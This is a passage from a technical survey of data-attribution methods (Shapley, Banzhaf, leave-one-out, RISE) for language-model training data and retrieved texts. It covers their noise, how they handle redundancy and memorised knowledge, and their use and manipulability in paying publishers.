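Permutation sampling draws $m$ random orders and averages what text $i$ adds in each. Suppose the value function is fixed and every marginal contribution is between 0 and 1. The contributions of text $i$ in different orders are independent, so we can apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value:

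$$\Pr\bigl[\,|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\,\bigr] \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

The probability that at least one of the $n$ estimates is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $2n e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this below $\delta$, we need

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 20 texts, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence for all the texts at once, this gives $\ln(800)/0.005$, or about 1,340 orders. Each order passes through 19 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so the estimate takes about 25,400 evaluations, compared with 1.05 million for the exact calculation. Doubling the texts to 40 raises the number of orders only to about 1,480, while the number of coalitions grows a million-fold. If texts can also lower the value, so that contributions range from −1 to 1, we need four times as many orders.

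An error of 0.05 is large for 20 texts that share a total value of 1, because their average score is also 0.05. We can be sure which of two texts scores higher only if their estimates differ by more than twice the error. The error must be below 0.01 to distinguish a publisher with a 4% share from a rival with 6%. That takes 25 times as many orders, or about 635,000 evaluations, which is more than half the number needed for the exact calculation.

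Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. A contribution between 0 and 1 that averages 0.05 has a standard deviation of at most 0.22, so 1,340 orders give a standard error of at most 0.006. But experiments with language models rarely use that many orders. For ten documents, 100 runs cover only about eleven orders, and a score of 0.1 can then have a standard error as high as 0.09.

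### Why two training runs disagree

Training a neural network usually starts from random parameters and uses random batches of data. Many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and the random choices determine which one the model reaches, so the value of a coalition depends partly on chance.

*Data Banzhaf* scored 20 small photographs, five of them mislabelled, by their effect on a neural network's accuracy, and repeated the calculation with five random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, so one run's ranking was almost no help in predicting another's. For both methods, less than 10% of the highest-scoring images stayed at the top in every run, whether "the top" meant a small group or half the images. With five runs, chance alone would keep about 6% of the top half there.

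Even the effect of one training example on one prediction is often too noisy to measure. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained image classifiers ten times with each training image and ten times without it, and kept five late versions of the model from each run. They tested whether the image's average effect on each test prediction differed from zero. When each run started from new parameters, the average p-value was 0.331 for a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 for a set of 500 photographs. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one measured if the true effect is zero, and researchers usually look for values below 0.05. If no image had any effect, the average would be about 0.5.

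When all runs started from the same parameters and only the batches differed, the average p-values fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model is more like this case. But larger models were noisier. Adding one layer to the two-layer network raised the average on the digits from 0.025 to 0.370. Some pairs of training and test images showed a stable effect in most of the experiments, but they were rare. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs, and finding them requires training the model many times.

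Stable scores can also be wrong. In the same tests, a method that measures the angle between the gradients of two examples had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, although the true effects varied much more between runs. Neither its average scores nor those of the other methods correlated with the true leave-one-out effects.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should predict how removing a text changes the whole distribution of results across training runs. In a small regression test, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. A Shapley value based on average performance gives this second example little credit for making the model more predictable.

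They also defend leave-one-out scores, which earlier researchers had found that attribution methods couldn't predict. In their view, the true effect of removing one example from a large dataset exists but is hard to see through the noise. Suppose that removing a text changes the average result by $d$, and that results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$. With $R$ runs on each side, the standard error of the estimated change is $s\sqrt{2/R}$. For the change to be twice its standard error, we need

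$$R = \frac{8s^2}{d^2}.$$

If the effect is a tenth as large as the variation between runs, we have to train the model 800 times with the text and 800 times without it.

Methods that follow a single training run, such as In-Run Data Shapley, need no retraining, and their scores for that run can be reproduced from the same record. Another run would give different scores. Reproducible scores can still be wrong, because the formulas can introduce the same error every time. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) traces some of this error to formulas that don't match the optimizer, batches or learning-rate schedule the developer used. In four settings, replacing a formula for plain gradient descent with one for AdamW, a version of Adam, brought the scores much closer to measured leave-one-out effects. In-Run Data Shapley can have this error when it uses plain gradient descent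 as a stand-in for Adam.

### When the rest of the data changes

A text's score also depends on the other texts in the training set. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, tested whether an example that looks helpful in one training set still looks helpful in another from the same source. They placed each of 50 examples in five training sets and compared the signs of its scores. The task was to classify sentences or pairs of sentences with BERT. The table gives the percentage of examples whose score changed sign at least once.

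| Dataset | Rule | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Leave-one-out | 86 | 38 | 90 |
| | Shapley | 30 | 50 | 46 |
| MR (film reviews) | Leave-one-out | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| | Shapley | 18 | 28 | 44 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | Leave-one-out | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| | Shapley | 28 | 36 | 48 |
| RTE (logical entailment) | Leave-one-out | 86 | 98 | 78 |
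| | Shapley | 56 | 54 | 66 |

If the signs were random, about 94% of examples would change sign at least once in five sets, so most of the leave-one-out results are close to chance. Shapley values kept the same sign more often in eleven of the twelve comparisons. But the average percentage of examples whose Shapley values change sign rises from 33 to 51 as the training set grows from 500 to 2,000 examples, and language models train on far more texts.

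These results look better for the Shapley value than the correlation of 0.038 in *Data Banzhaf*, but the two experiments measure different things. To save computation, Wang, Lin and colleagues estimated the Shapley values with kernel regression instead of fine-tuning. Kernel regression is deterministic, so their Shapley scores don't include random variation from training.

They also give a theoretical argument. Let $\tau_k$ be the average contribution of an example to coalitions of $k$ others, and $\delta_k$ its variance over resampled datasets. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the score has the wrong sign is at most the variance of the score divided by the square of its average. This gives the bounds

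$$\beta_{\text{Shapley}} \le \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \delta_k}{\bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \tau_k\bigr)^2}, \qquad \beta_{\text{LOO}} \le \frac{\delta_{n-1}}{\tau_{n-1}^2}.$$

As a training set grows, one more example usually matters less and its measured effect becomes noisier. If both assumptions hold, the upper bound on the error is smaller for Shapley values. The table is better evidence than the theorem, because a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the error is smaller.

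### Changing the weights to resist noise

Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf keep the marginal contributions but average them with different weights. We can describe all these rules in the same way. Choose a number $t$ between 0 and 1, let each of the other texts join the coalition with probability $t$, and measure what text $i$ adds. The Shapley value draws $t$ uniformly, leave-one-out always uses $t = 1$, and the Banzhaf value always uses $t = 1/2$. Beta Shapley draws $t$ from a beta distribution with two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so that a coalition of $s$ other texts has the weight

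$$p(s) = \frac{B(s + \beta,\; n - 1 - s + \alpha)}{B(\alpha, \beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives the Shapley value. With $\alpha = 16$ and $\beta = 1$, the average coalition contains only 1/17 of the other texts.

Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, favour small coalitions because one example makes little difference to a model that has already learned from many others. In their tests with 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, the contributions of clean and mislabelled examples were clearly different in small coalitions but indistinguishable in coalitions of more than about 150. They measured how well each method detected wrong labels by its F1 score, which is high only if the method finds most of them and raises few false alarms. The average F1 score over 15 datasets was 0.458 for Beta Shapley with $\alpha = 16$, 0.411 for Data Shapley and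 0.178 for leave-one-out. Using only coalitions of one other example gave 0.442, so the smallest coalitions alone did not work best. Data Shapley did slightly better at choosing which examples to remove from the full dataset, where large coalitions matter more.

Their classifier involved little or no chance in training, and Beta Shapley offers less protection when the values themselves are noisy. Suppose the measured value of each coalition contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise in a text's score then has variance

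$$2\sigma^2 \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p(|S|)^2.$$

The weights add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, as in the Banzhaf value. The table shows the result for ten texts and $\sigma = 0.3$.

| Rule | Typical coalition | Noise in each score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | all the other texts | 0.42 |
| Beta Shapley, $\alpha = 16$, $\beta = 1$ | none or one of the others | 0.27 |
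| Shapley value | any size, equally often | 0.065 |
| Banzhaf value | about half the others | 0.019 |

Low noise doesn't help if the real differences between texts shrink as well, so *Data Banzhaf* compares the rules by their safety margin. For two texts whose average contributions differ by at least $\tau$ at every coalition size, this is the smallest total disturbance of the coalition values that could reverse their order. With ten texts, the Shapley value's margin is about 5.8 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is 16 times, the largest of any semivalue. In the test with 20 photographs, the rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values. The guarantee doesn't cover pairs of texts that are hard to tell apart at some coalition size, which are common in large training sets.

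More stable rankings didn't always find more errors. On 13 datasets with 10% of the labels wrong, the team flagged the lowest-scoring tenth of the examples. Banzhaf values caught more wrong labels than Shapley values on eight datasets and fewer on four, but on average Shapley values caught slightly more, 35% against 33%. Leave-one-out caught 12%, and random flagging would catch 10%. When the team used the scores to decide how often to train on each example, Banzhaf values produced more accurate models than Shapley values on 12 datasets and equally accurate ones on the other, though the average gain was less than one percentage point.

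The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. We can draw random coalitions and subtract the average value of those without a text from the average value of those with it. Every evaluation helps to score every text, so the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows as $\log n$, compared with roughly $n \log n$ for permutation sampling.

The drawback of Banzhaf scores is that they lack efficiency, so they don't always add up to 1. When a question requires L and either R1 or R2, the scores add up to 5/4, and when it requires all three texts, they add up to 3/4. A platform with a fixed sum to pay out would have to rescale the scores for each question, which breaks additivity.

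### Judge models

With retrieved texts, much of the variation in scores comes from grading. Patel and colleagues give an example with two answers to a question about whether the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist. Both answers said that she was and named the same two memoirs. A judge model graded each answer ten times, with no variation between repetitions, but the first answer's mean score was 0.3 and the second's was 1.0 because they were worded differently.

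The model had written the first answer from four relevant texts and the second from the same four plus an irrelevant one. The irrelevant text therefore had a marginal contribution of 0.7 to that coalition. With six candidate texts, a coalition of four has a weight of 1/30, so this one chance difference would add about 0.02 to the irrelevant text's Shapley value. Grading the same answers again wouldn't correct it. We would have to generate several answers from each coalition to average out differences in wording.

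Many such accidents give irrelevant texts tiny scores, so the order of these texts at the bottom of the ranking is mostly noise. Patel and colleagues set scores below 0.05 to zero and rescaled the rest for every method they compared with MaxShapley. They did not do this for MaxShapley itself, which already gives unsupported texts a score of zero. This clipping changed the agreement with human labels by at most 0.05. It affected rankings more, in one case raising the rank correlation between MaxShapley and the exact Shapley values by 0.113.

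Clipping is reasonable with six texts, when the average share is about 0.17. With 20 texts, the average share is 0.05, so the same threshold could remove texts that contributed nearly as much as the average. A publisher scoring 0.049 would also receive nothing, while one scoring 0.051 would be paid in full.

The order of the texts in the prompt also affects the scores, because language models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a long input. Patel and colleagues tested this with MaxShapley on 30 questions that each had two relevant texts. Agreement with human labels, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.12 higher when the relevant texts came first than when the order was random. Finding both relevant texts instead of only one would produce a difference that large if it happened in five or six of the questions. Patel and colleagues now shuffle the texts before every call.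 This prevents any publisher from having a permanent advantage, but the score from any single call still depends partly on the shuffle.

### Comparisons that survive the noise

Shapley scores can separate the top of a ranking from the bottom even when each text's position is unreliable. On average across the 13 datasets, flagging the lowest-scoring tenth caught more than three times as many wrong labels as chance. On the three image datasets, it caught only 14% to 15%, not much better than chance. For retrieved texts, Nematov and colleagues found that most estimation methods agree with the exact scores on the most important document. These results don't justify treating a small difference between two scores as real.

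Scoring an owner's whole collection should be more reliable than scoring its texts separately. With only a handful of owners, there is no need to sample orders, and a collection is likely to have a larger effect than a single text. If ten texts together have ten times the effect of one, the 800 training runs on each side in the earlier example fall to 8. The gain is smaller if the texts overlap. Nobody has yet shown how stable the scores of real collections are, because the experiments that repeated Shapley scores across training runs or datasets all scored single examples.

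## What happens when texts repeat one another or the model already knows the answer

Overlapping texts would be hard to score even if the scores had no randomness. Suppose either of two retrieved pages is enough for the model to answer. Each page has a leave-one-out score of zero, which correctly tells a reader that deleting only that page would not change the answer. Each has a Shapley score of one half, which a platform can use to divide a fixed payment. A fact-checker who asks whether each page supports the answer would give both full marks. All three scores are correct, but they answer different questions, and a user who takes one for another will draw the wrong conclusion.

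The gap between the rules depends on how much an extra copy adds. If the game consists of $k$ identical texts, and $f(j)$ is the value of having $j$ of them, with $f(0) = 0$, each text scores

$$\phi = \frac{f(k)}{k}, \qquad \phi^{\text{LOO}} = f(k) - f(k-1).$$

Suppose one copy of a text raises the probability of the original answer from 1% to 80%, and a second copy raises it to 90%. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the pair is worth 6.5 bits. Each copy has a Shapley value of 3.2 bits but a leave-one-out score of only 0.17 bits.

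A second copy can have some effect because a language model may treat repetition as evidence. Koopman (2026) raises this risk in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* and cites research in which repeating a passage word for word did not significantly change whether the answer was correct, but did change the model's attribution of the answer. Overlap can also interfere with estimation, so *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* leaves out a step of KernelSHAP that assumes independent inputs.

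### Scoring only what the other texts lack

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeating a text should never make it look more important. In its example, someone asks three people the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats A's advice, and C gives different directions. The person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want an explanation to credit A and give B and C almost nothing.

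Their method, RISE, scores each part of a prompt by its conditional mutual information with the output:

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, Y \mid C_{-i}), \qquad \text{RISE}_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j}.$$

Here $C_i$ is one part of the prompt (such as an instruction or a retrieved passage), $C_{-i}$ is the rest of the prompt, and $Y$ is the model's output. $\Delta_i$ measures how much our uncertainty about $Y$ falls when we learn $C_i$, if we already know $C_{-i}$. Like leave-one-out, it counts only what a part adds to all the others, but it is an average over many prompts, and RISE rescales the results to add up to 1.

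The formula doesn't give the result Sengupta and colleagues want for the café. Anyone who knows A's advice also knows B's, and vice versa, so both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues prove this for exact copies. C also scores zero, so the total is zero and the scores can't be divided by it. Adding a copy can reduce the original's score from high to zero, which contradicts their statement that adding a redundant text leaves every other score unchanged.

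RISE was tested on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, mainly with GPT-2. Each prompt was split into instructions, a question and passages. Then instructions were repeated, partial copies of passages were added, or the text was paraphrased or reordered. Scores were compared only when the model's answer stayed the same. A measure called Dup-Split is low when the credit stays on one copy and higher when it spreads over several.

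| Method | Stability of the ranking | Dup-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (the weights the model gives to each part) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Deleting parts of the prompt | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.50 |

RISE spread credit over copies less than deletion did, but more than attention did. Its rankings were also the least stable. Sengupta and colleagues think this instability is a sign that RISE is moving credit away from copies, but a user couldn't tell those shifts from noise. A separate breakdown gives RISE a Dup-Split of 0.06 to 0.10 and a stability of about 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

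In another test, with 30 examples of overlapping text, attention scored 0.84 on a similar measure of splitting. RISE and leave-one-out both scored 0.0139. Their other results, including the standard deviations, were also identical, so RISE probably added nothing to leave-one-out in this test.

RISE and deletion differed most in how they treated the user's question. In one prompt, deletion gave the question 92% of the credit, while a light version of RISE gave it almost none and divided the credit among the instructions and passages. Sengupta and colleagues count this in favour of RISE, since a question isn't evidence. But the model needs the question, and nobody could reconstruct most questions from the passages alone, so the question should score highly by RISE's own definition. Shapley methods for retrieved texts already avoid this problem by keeping the question in every coalition and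 scoring only the retrieved texts.

### The model's memory as another copy

A retrieved page that states a fact the model learned in training is redundant, much as a second page stating the same fact would be. By the efficiency property, the Shapley scores of the retrieved texts add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. If the texts raise the model's chance of answering correctly from 1% to 100%, they share 99 percentage points of credit. If they raise it from 95% to 100%, they share only 5, however clearly they state the answer.

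Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) by fine-tuning models to teach them some of the material. They gave each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity six passages, three from documents used in the fine-tuning and three from documents left out of it. They then compared the passages' scores before and after fine-tuning.

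Without any passages, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 76.6% afterwards. Qwen3 8B went from 53.8% to 96.8%. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the maximum gain in accuracy that could be divided among the passages from 57.8 to 23.4 percentage points for Llama, and from 46.2 to 3.2 for Qwen. The noise in the scores may not shrink with the total gain, so the ranking of the passages may also become less reliable.

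The team tested ContextCite, TokenShapley, TracLLM and AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out. Their version of TracLLM combines leave-one-out with the value of each passage alone. None of the four methods computes exact Shapley values for whole passages, so the results provide little direct evidence about such values. After fine-tuning, scores from the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability shifted downwards, as expected from the formula. TokenShapley's scores, which depend on the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

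Rankings changed a lot after fine-tuning for all four methods. Agreement between the old and new rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means the same order. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.32, so the lowest results are close to chance. Some of the change may come from noise in the rankings or from other effects of fine-tuning, not from the new knowledge.

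A consistent ranking wasn't necessarily a good one. Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the top-scoring passage was sufficient and necessary for the original model, by measuring how much of the accuracy gain from all six passages it recovered alone and how much of that gain disappeared without it. On Llama, TokenShapley had the most consistent rankings of the four methods. Its top passage recovered 46% of the gain, but deleting that passage removed only 6%. TracLLM tied for the least consistent rankings, but its top passage recovered 50% of the gain, and deleting it removed 75%.

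The team also used the scores to predict whether each passage came from the fine-tuning documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The test was nearly impossible for methods that delete passages, because it used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. Deleting a passage would therefore usually make little difference, whether or not it came from the fine-tuning documents. The correct labels also record where each passage came from, which may not be what the model relied on.

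Trinh and colleagues think a faithful method should give a supporting passage the same score whether or not the model already knows its contents. That is reasonable if the score measures support, but not if it measures what the passage changed. If we treat the model's memory of a fact as a player, M, and either M or page A is enough to answer, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. The usual game for retrieved texts never removes M, so A's score is zero. To give A 1/2, we would need a model that hadn't learned the fact, which the company running the search engine rarely has.

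The company can at least report $v(\emptyset)$ with the scores, which takes one run of the model without any texts. When $v(\emptyset)$ is high, a page's low score may only mean that the model could answer without it. MaxShapley avoids this problem for users who only want to measure how well a page supports the answer.

### Finding out which source the model used

It is often impossible to tell from an answer whether the model read a fact or remembered it, because both can produce the same words. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal state with and without a Wikipedia passage, and uses the difference to predict whether the passage was old enough to have been in the training data. Across nine models, this method ranked a random old passage above a random new one 71% to 95% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% for methods based on how probable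 the passage's words were. But the signal collapsed on another benchmark, MIMIR. As the team acknowledges, even a correct prediction shows only that the model could have remembered the passage, not that it did.

A better test would use answers whose source we know. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) builds pairs of examples in which the model can answer only from the prompt or only from memory. These examples don't settle the disputed cases, in which both sources are available.

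Asking the model where its answer came from is easier, but its reply doesn't measure whether the document changed the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gave four models documents and questions about familiar facts, then asked them whether each answer came from the document or their own knowledge. With a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, the models typically answered "Paris" and named the document as the source. With an irrelevant document, they still answered "Paris" but named their own knowledge. Deleting the first document would therefore not have changed the answer.

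The team also found that the models based these reports on a trace of how they had processed the question. A language model stores intermediate results for each word it reads and uses them to process later words. When the team replaced or removed the stored results for the document after the model had answered, the reported source never changed. When they copied in the stored results for the question and answer from a run that had reported a different source, the report changed every time. The trace may record that a helpful document was available, that the model used it, or both. The team kept only runs with the expected answer and report, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reports are right.

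### Repeated facts in training data

Attribution for training texts is hard to check because nobody can be sure which documents taught a large model a familiar fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with CATT, a benchmark of invented facts that appear only in its own documents. A 4-billion-parameter model learns these facts from the documents. Some are new functions that always return the same value, and others are arbitrary rules, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to a particular queue.

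In the main experiments, the model learned 50 facts, each from between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. For the functions, the team could also add distractors, which are one-line texts with the same form and answer as the test question but about another function. If $N$ documents state a fact, the test measures what fraction of a method's $N$ highest-scoring documents state it. The table gives results for functions, where EK-FAC and TRAK are the gradient-based methods from the retraining tests and BM25 only compares words.

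| Documents per fact | Distractors | TRAK | EK-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 50 | No | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 50 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Redundancy is only one reason for the drop between 1 and 50 documents per fact. The number of training steps stayed about the same, so the model read each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only 4 times when there were 50. TRAK also compresses its gradients heavily, and a version with less compression fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. EK-FAC estimates the effect of a small change to one document, which may be close to zero when 49 others state the same fact. If EK-FAC then ranks that document low, it has missed a supporting text but hasn't necessarily misestimated the text's effect. BM25 did well because the function names and the words in the rules were distinctive.

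High scores for distractors are harder to justify, because distractors contain nothing about the function in question. The team scored individual tokens to find out what went wrong. The evidence for a fact was in a few tokens, such as the function's return value, but the methods diluted it by averaging over the whole document. Averaging by length also favoured the distractors, which had about 12 tokens, compared with about 240 for the real documents.

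The usual training loss makes dilution worse. If the model gives the correct next token probability $p$, its cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. Yu, Wang and colleagues replaced this with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, when computing scores. The gradients of the two losses are related by

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

With cross-entropy, a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence has only a hundredth of the gradient it would have with log-odds. So the better the model has learned a fact, the less the tokens stating it count towards the document's score. Retrieved texts have a similar problem, since a page gets little credit for information the model already has.

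The team then changed the loss and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, the fraction of correct documents started at 0.01 for a method that multiplies gradients directly. Selecting tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. On average across all tasks, the two changes added 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods that allowed them. The rules task remained difficult, and EK-FAC, the best gradient-based method on it, improved only from 0.19 to 0.55.

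CATT doesn't test Shapley scores. In-Run Data Shapley also multiplies cross-entropy gradients, but at every training step, including early ones when the model has not fully learned the fact, so it might lose less of the evidence. TracIn, which uses eight points during training, found only 21% of the correct documents on average, even without distractors.

The team also ran a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of real facts that labels the training examples stating them. They chose 50 facts that a small model had learned, removed 11,522 of about 1.56 million training examples, and retrained the model eight times for each gradient-based selection. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the 50 facts.

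| How the team chose the examples | Published version | With log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 |
| Multiplying gradients directly | 7 | 22 |
| BM25 | 15 | – |
| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 9 | – |

TRAK improves by a factor of 4.9 before rounding. But removing every example labelled as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so finding the texts that state a fact is a different task from finding the texts the model needs. Some of the influential examples seem to have taught the model what kind of answer to give. Removing the examples selected by log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kinds, by 8 to 15 points. A royalty based on these scores would therefore partly pay for texts that never mention the fact.

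### Groups, owners and independent sources

One remedy is to score similar texts as a group. RISE gives each of two exact copies zero, but the pair's joint score, $I(Y; C_g \mid C_{-g})$ for a group $g$, equals the score one copy would get without the other. Leave-one-out can also score a pair by deleting both texts. With ten retrieved texts, testing every pair takes only 45 extra runs of the model. If deleting two texts together hurts the answer far more than deleting them separately, either text can substitute for the other. Cluster Shapley applies grouping to Shapley scores, although merging texts can change how much credit the other texts get.

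Scoring owners instead of individual texts removes some of the same ambiguity. Suppose three pages each give the answer, and one publisher owns two of them while another owns the third. The Shapley value gives the first publisher 2/3 of the credit if the players are pages and 1/2 if they are owners. An owner may also have supplied the same article both for training and in the prompt. Deleting it from the prompt may change nothing, because the model learned the article in training, but leaving out the owner removes both copies. Removing the training copy requires training another model, and scoring owners doesn't help when different owners publish the same news agency story.

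Some readers want repetition to count, because agreement between independent sources is a reason to believe a claim. Patel and colleagues offer a bonus for corroboration, but they warn that copies of one story would earn it too. A grading guide in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) suggests a way to separate the two cases. Under this guide, a judge model traces each cited source to its evidence root, the place where its support for the claim originates. Reposts, articles based on one press release and several channels of one organisation share a root. Two reporters who gathered evidence about an event separately have different roots, even if their articles are similar.

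The guide grades search agents and doesn't divide credit, but we can combine it with the bonus. Suppose $k$ texts fully support a key point. Let the value of a coalition be $1 + \lambda(r - 1)$ if its supporting texts have $r \ge 1$ different roots, and zero if it has none. This is $1 - \lambda$ for having any support plus $\lambda$ for each root, so by additivity a text's Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1-\lambda}{k} + \frac{\lambda}{k_i},$$

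where $k_i$ is the number of texts with the same root as text $i$. The table applies this to three copies of an agency story and one independent report, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Rule | Three copies together | Independent report | Report's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Bonus for every extra text | 1.875 | 0.625 | 25% |
| Bonus for every extra root | 0.875 | 0.625 | 42% |
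| Bonus for every extra root, with each root as one player | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

A bonus for every extra text raises the total but doesn't change these four texts' shares of it. Counting roots moves credit to the independent report, but the result then depends on whether the judge can identify the roots. That will be difficult when an article rewrites a press release without mentioning it.

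## Whether the scores can be relied on to pay authors

Paying authors fairly requires scores that are accurate even for a small publisher at the bottom of the ranking. Text owners must be able to check the calculation, since the company that runs it is usually also the one that pays them. The scoring rule also has to withstand manipulation, because a publisher gains by raising its own score and a developer may gain by lowering everyone's.

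Hardinges and Bejan point out that the training examples behind an output are unlikely to carry any information about who wrote them, so even a perfectly accurate score might not show whom to pay.

### Payments that companies already make

Google has been testing payments for content that contributes to its AI answers. About 100 publishers take part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. One publisher earned more than $1 million over a year and another has received roughly $50,000 to $60,000, according to the same report as cited in Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026). Schwartz's *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (2026), which also cites The Information, reports that the payments equal about 0.1% of the publishers' advertising revenue.

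Little is known about how Google measures a contribution. Erickson, a Google vice president, describes in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* a pilot for websites that help keep AI answers fresh and factual through grounding (basing an answer on retrieved texts), but gives no formula and doesn't mention Shapley values. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that publishers see a monthly earnings figure with some history but no explanation of it. Google pays only when it judges that a text contributed significantly. If it applies that test to each answer separately, a page that contributes slightly to a million answers earns nothing.

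*Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that participants find the payments uneven and hard to track from month to month. A publisher whose payment halves can't tell whether users asked different questions, Google changed its rule, or the measure is noisy. In June 2026, the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to publish an explanation of how it attributes search content. The order concerns credit to sources, so the explanation may not show how Google calculates payments.

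One company that sells web access to AI agents, Parallel (2026), does say that it pays each source according to an estimate of the source's Shapley value in the agent's work. On its platform, Index, which launched in May, site owners can look up which queries their content answers, how often agents refer to it and how unique its contribution is. The launch announcement doesn't define the value function or explain how Parallel estimates the scores, so publishers can't repeat the calculation. Fortune (2026), itself a member of Index, notes that publishers may also worry about depending on another intermediary.

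The non-profit OpenMined is experimenting with Shapley values for retrieved texts and has tested charts that show readers how much each source contributed to an answer. Hardinges and Bejan describe this work but give no figures for its accuracy. They also mention two schemes that pay on other grounds. ProRata bases payments on attribution but hasn't published its method. Perplexity's Comet Plus pays publishers for visits to their pages, citations in answers and actions that agents take on the pages. An auditor can count these events, but the count doesn't measure how much a page contributed to an answer.

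### Copies and split identities

Suppose publishers A and B each have one page with the fact that answers a question. Either page is enough, so each publisher gets 1/2. A then posts two more copies, and the search engine retrieves all four pages. Each page now scores 1/4, so A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4, although the answer is no better than before. With $k$ pages, A gets $k/(k+1)$. The egalitarian least core would give the same shares, and leave-one-out would give everyone zero.

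A publisher can also gain by splitting its material between accounts. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which a result needs data from both A and B, so each gets 1/2 of the credit. If A divides its data between two accounts so that the result needs all three accounts, each account gets 1/3 and A's total rises to 2/3. The example proves that no rule can both pay registered accounts their exact Shapley values and make false names unprofitable in every game. This holds even if every coalition of accounts is worth 0 or 1 and adding data never lowers a coalition's value.

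Each additional account gains A less than the one before: a second adds 1/6 of the total value, a third adds 1/12 and a fourth adds 1/20. If opening an account costs a tenth of the value at stake, A will open only one extra account. But accounts cost almost nothing on most of the web, and a publisher can use the same ones for thousands of questions.

The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, removes A's incentive to add copies or accounts in these examples. A's $k$ copies or accounts together score $k/2^k$, which is 1/2 for one or two and 3/8 for three. But all $k+1$ players have equal scores, so if a platform rescales the scores to divide a fixed sum, A again receives $k/(k+1)$ of it.

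Another remedy is to treat each owner as one player, so that A's three copies enter and leave every coalition together and A gets 1/2. This fails if A registers each copy under a different name. The table shows A's share in the example with one shared fact.

| Who counts as a player | One page each | A posts three copies under one name | A posts three copies under three names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each page, with scores added up by owner | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
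| Each registered name | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Each verified owner | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

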